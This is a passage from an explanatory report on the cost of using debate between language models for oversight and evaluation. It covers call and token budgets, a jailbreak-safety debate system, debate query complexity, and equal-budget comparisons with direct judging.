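Debates between copies of one model don't show what happens when one side is more skilled. To find out, the team can have each of the three models defend the right answer against each of the three defending the wrong one. This gives nine pairings and 63,000 calls.

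| Design | Debater calls | Judge calls | All calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging, informed judges | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 24 million |
| Three debater models in self-play, blind judges | 9,000 | 12,000 | 21,000 | 67.5 million |
| All nine pairings, blind judges | 27,000 | 36,000 | 63,000 | 202.5 million |

In the self-play design, the judges make more than half the calls, but the debaters use 84% of the input tokens, so the number of calls is a poor guide to cost. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, direct judging costs $24 and self-play about $68. If the debaters' models cost $10 per million, self-play costs about $578. Private reasoning and failed runs add to these costs.

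The full four-cell design also needs blind judges working alone, which adds very few tokens, and informed judges who read the debates. The informed judges take 12,000 calls of 6,900 tokens each, or about 83 million tokens, more than it takes to generate all the debates. Caching would reduce the cost, since each judge reads the same report six times, once for every combination of debater model and order.

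Kenton and colleagues made roughly five million model calls in 2024 on 1,152 questions, or about 4,300 calls per question. A three-round debate with four drafts and one selection call per speech takes 30 calls, and four judges bring the total to 34. Even with consultancy and direct judging added, the main comparison can account for only a small part of the five million. Most of the calls presumably came from testing variations on it.

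### Who pays when debate trains a model

In an online exchange, a commentator found it odd that the 2024 comparison didn't discuss compute costs, and shared an estimate by Claude. Reading the article would cost 1.2 to 1.5 times as much as asking the question directly, consultancy 6 to 8 times, debate 8 to 10 times, and the open versions 7 to 11 times. Best-of-N sampling would multiply these costs by N, and larger debater models would multiply them again.

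The estimate for debate is close to 6.5, but Claude used a different baseline for all its estimates, a judge that reads only the question. If the question has 200 tokens, adding the trial report makes the prompt 31 times as long, so the estimate of 1.2 to 1.5 can hold only for very short articles. One of the researchers replied that they had not checked the estimates carefully and that how much the article adds depends on its length.

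The researcher's main objection was that the commentator had priced the wrong use of debate. Since debate is meant for training, users would normally take one answer from the trained model, and the training cost would be spread over all its answers. If debate adds $1 million to the cost of training and the model gives a billion answers, each answer costs a tenth of a cent more. The researcher saw little advantage in using debate to produce verdicts one at a time, and a team that does so pays the full multiple for every verdict.

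The later training experiment at Google DeepMind gives some idea of the resources training requires, though not in dollars. The critic added little to the computation for each judged solution, raising the number of model calls from nine to ten, because the judge already voted eight times. But Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps to reach peak accuracy because of the changes that kept training stable. Learning one role may also have interfered with learning the other. Separate models would avoid this but take twice as much memory.

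### Cheap debaters against an expensive judge

In the systems described so far, debaters add to the cost of judging. A system with debaters can still be cheaper if small models replace a large one. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The dataset had 11,100 responses that people had rated for safety. In the debate system, a critic looked for harm in the response, a defender answered, and a judge gave a risk score. All three used Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Before the debate, the system filtered out obvious refusals, removed irrelevant text and chose five aspects of safety to debate.

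The table gives agreement with the human ratings as Cohen's kappa, and the cost at prices from July and August 2025.

| System | Rounds | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 0 | 0.759 | $9.03 |

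Three rounds of debate more than tripled the cost of the small system, but it still cost less than half as much as GPT-4o and agreed with people almost as often. The first round produced about three quarters of the total gain. Later rounds were fairly cheap, partly because the system stopped when both sides gave the same risk level or started to repeat themselves. The decline after the third round is too small to show that longer debates make the results worse, particularly since all the responses come from attempts at the same 100 harmful goals.

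The preparation also added to the cost. A version with no debate and none of the preparatory steps cost $0.60 and reached a kappa of 0.520, so the full system cost almost seven times as much. Spending more didn't guarantee better verdicts, since an earlier multi-agent system running on the same small model cost $4.30 and reached only 0.555. Lin and colleagues didn't compare their debates with a plain majority vote by Qwen3-14B at the same price, so it is unclear whether the arguments or the extra computation produced the gain.

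*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, by Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026), raises the same question. GPT-4-Turbo played advocates, a judge and a jury that chose between pairs of answers from MT-Bench. In the short version, three advocates for each answer wrote at the same time. In the long version, one advocate for each answer argued for up to five rounds, and a program ended the debate when the judge's scores settled or the budget ran out.

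| System | Agreement with people | Tokens per case | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 72.5% | 850 | 1 |
| One round, three advocates for each answer | 85.1% | 3,050 | 3.6 |
| Up to five rounds, one advocate for each answer | 86.3% | 4,650 | 5.5 |

The stopping rule ended 58% of the longer debates by the second round and cut token use by 40% compared with always running five rounds. Forcing debates to continue changed only 6% of the verdicts. Harrasse and colleagues report that the long version costs 4.65 times as much as a single judge, but the ratio from their token counts is 5.5. Even those counts look low, probably because they leave out much of the rereading. In the short version, six advocates, a judge and five jurors make 12 calls that average about 250 tokens each, but a single judge needed 850 for the same case.

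It is also unclear how much the debate contributed. Agreement rose from 72.5% with one juror to 81.3% with five, and to 85.1% when the jurors had different personas, such as a retired ethics professor. The judge working without a debate also scored 72.5%. If the single juror had read the debate, the debate added nothing. If the one-juror figure is just that judge's score repeated, the test doesn't separate the effect of debate from the effect of voting.

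### Saving the judge's time

When the judge is a person, reading time also costs money. At 240 words a minute, the trial report takes about 19 minutes to read and the six speeches take about three. If the judge earns $60 an hour, the debate saves about $16 of reading time. The debaters' 37,800 input tokens cost 38 cents at $10 per million. Debate may therefore multiply the computing bill and still be much cheaper overall, provided the verdicts are good enough.

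Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied how little a judge could read in principle. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits of the input and transcript combined that the judge must inspect to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest side plays perfectly. This measure excludes anything the debaters write that the judge doesn't inspect.

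Their method is a form of cross-examination. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with s simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values. Alice writes down the result of every step. If her final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob gives its number. The judge needs log₂ s bits to read that number, and three more to check the step's result and its two inputs. So

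Debate Query Complexity ≤ log₂ s + 3

The judge inspects about 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps and about 43 for one with a trillion, because each thousandfold increase in length adds only about ten bits.

The main result covers all the problems that debate can decide efficiently:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

The length of the input in bits is n, and DQC(f) is the Debate Query Complexity of the question f. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE, the class from the 2018 proposal, by allowing a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input length. The equation means that the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with n for problems in PSPACE/poly, and for no others. No method can do much better, because a judge must read at least log₂ n bits whenever the answer can depend on every part of the input. Letting the judge choose at random what to inspect,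 and err up to a third of the time, reduces the number of bits it must read by at most three.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is log₂ n, but O(log n) allows any constant factor. A problem that needed 3 log₂ n queries would take about 60, which is still very little reading.

Cross-examination reduces the judge's work by giving more to the debaters. Alice must write down a million steps and Bob must check them, so the method makes sense when the judge's time is worth far more than theirs. The theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which sets aside the problem of obfuscated arguments.

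The savings also require a question with an exact definition and a judge whose checking procedure everyone knows. There is no agreed way to calculate, for example, whether the dropouts undermine the trial. An LLM judge normally processes everything in its prompt, so the system would have to send it only the disputed step. A person can look at a single step, but may need several pages of context to understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power, opaque judges and human values among the open problems, and ask whether debates between real language models would show the same savings.

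### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to reduce token use is to stop after one critique, since rebuttals made no measurable difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. A critic and an informed judge who each read the trial report once use about 12,150 tokens, twice as many as direct judging. Ji's panel, by contrast, made six calls per claim, half of them for a largely repetitive second round.

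Another option is to debate only the items on which the direct judge is unsure. If the judge reads every report and a fifth of them go on to a three-round debate before a blind judge, the average item uses 6,000 + 0.2 × 38,700 = 13,740 tokens, or 2.3 times as many as direct judging. Choosing the right fifth is difficult because a judge that has overlooked the dropout table may be very confident, and its mistake would then never reach the debaters. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested a way of choosing that needs only the results of three initial votes. As the title indicates, such signals are better at finding cases where debate is safe than cases where it helps. A team that selects items this way should also debate a random sample of the confident verdicts to estimate how many errors it is missing.

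A pilot can prevent problems in a large grid. With 50 items, one debater model in self-play, two judges and one order, direct judging and debate together take 500 calls and about 2.6 million input tokens. That is enough to find unreadable replies, measure how much private reasoning the models produce, and estimate how often debate changes a verdict. But the sample is too small to decide whether debate works, because if a fifth of the verdicts change, 50 items can reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more.

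The pilot should also check for a better critic and a judge that verifies the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both before deployment. If either is missing, the full grid is probably a waste of money.

After the pilot, the team can cut the parts of the design that don't serve its main question. If it randomises the order instead of running both orders, it needs half as many judge calls. Self-play needs a third as many debates as the nine pairings, and the team can spend the money saved on more items, which make every comparison more precise.

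### An equal budget for the direct judge

If debate uses 38,700 tokens and outperforms a direct judge, the extra computation may be the reason. With almost the same number of tokens, a direct judge could read the trial report six times and take a vote. Caching would further reduce the computation needed for the repeated readings.

Most experiments with equal budgets have tested groups of models that answer a question together, without a separate judge. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) had three copies of a model discuss a question for three rounds, and compared the result with a majority vote over nine independent answers. Across 23 models, discussion beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on the three benchmarks that left room for improvement, but it had no advantage over the majority vote. Almost all of the benefit from discussion came from the first exchange.

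*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared discussion with voting under the same token limits, from 6,000 to 32,000. The differences in accuracy ranged from −0.40 to +0.67 points, all within the margin of error. Both methods did better than a single model given a larger token limit. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 88.9% of the time alone and 93.7% with discussion. But the single model stopped after about 280 tokens, so it didn't use the extra tokens it was allowed.

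Debate sometimes used more tokens and produced less accurate answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a small Qwen model scored 66.7% on hard general-knowledge questions and used 6,170 tokens when each revised its answers alone. When the copies debated, they scored 60.7% and used 17,401 tokens. *PACE* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of 260 set-ups in which models used tools. Adding agents helped less as the single model got better, and made results worse once that model scored above about 45%.

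These results don't carry over directly to debates before a judge. A blind judge can't learn what the trial report contains by voting nine times. In that case, the sensible use of the extra money is to show it the report, which Kumar and colleagues found more valuable than switching to a better model. When the judge already has the report, independent votes are the closest equivalent to the tests above.

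A fair experiment therefore gives the direct judge the same total budget as the debate, including private reasoning and the higher price of the debaters' models. The team can spend it on several votes, a longer analysis or a stronger judge, and should choose among these using pilot items rather than pick the direct judge's best result afterwards. But if the judge misses the dropout table in all six readings, all six votes will agree on the wrong answer, and a debater that finds the table may be worth the money.
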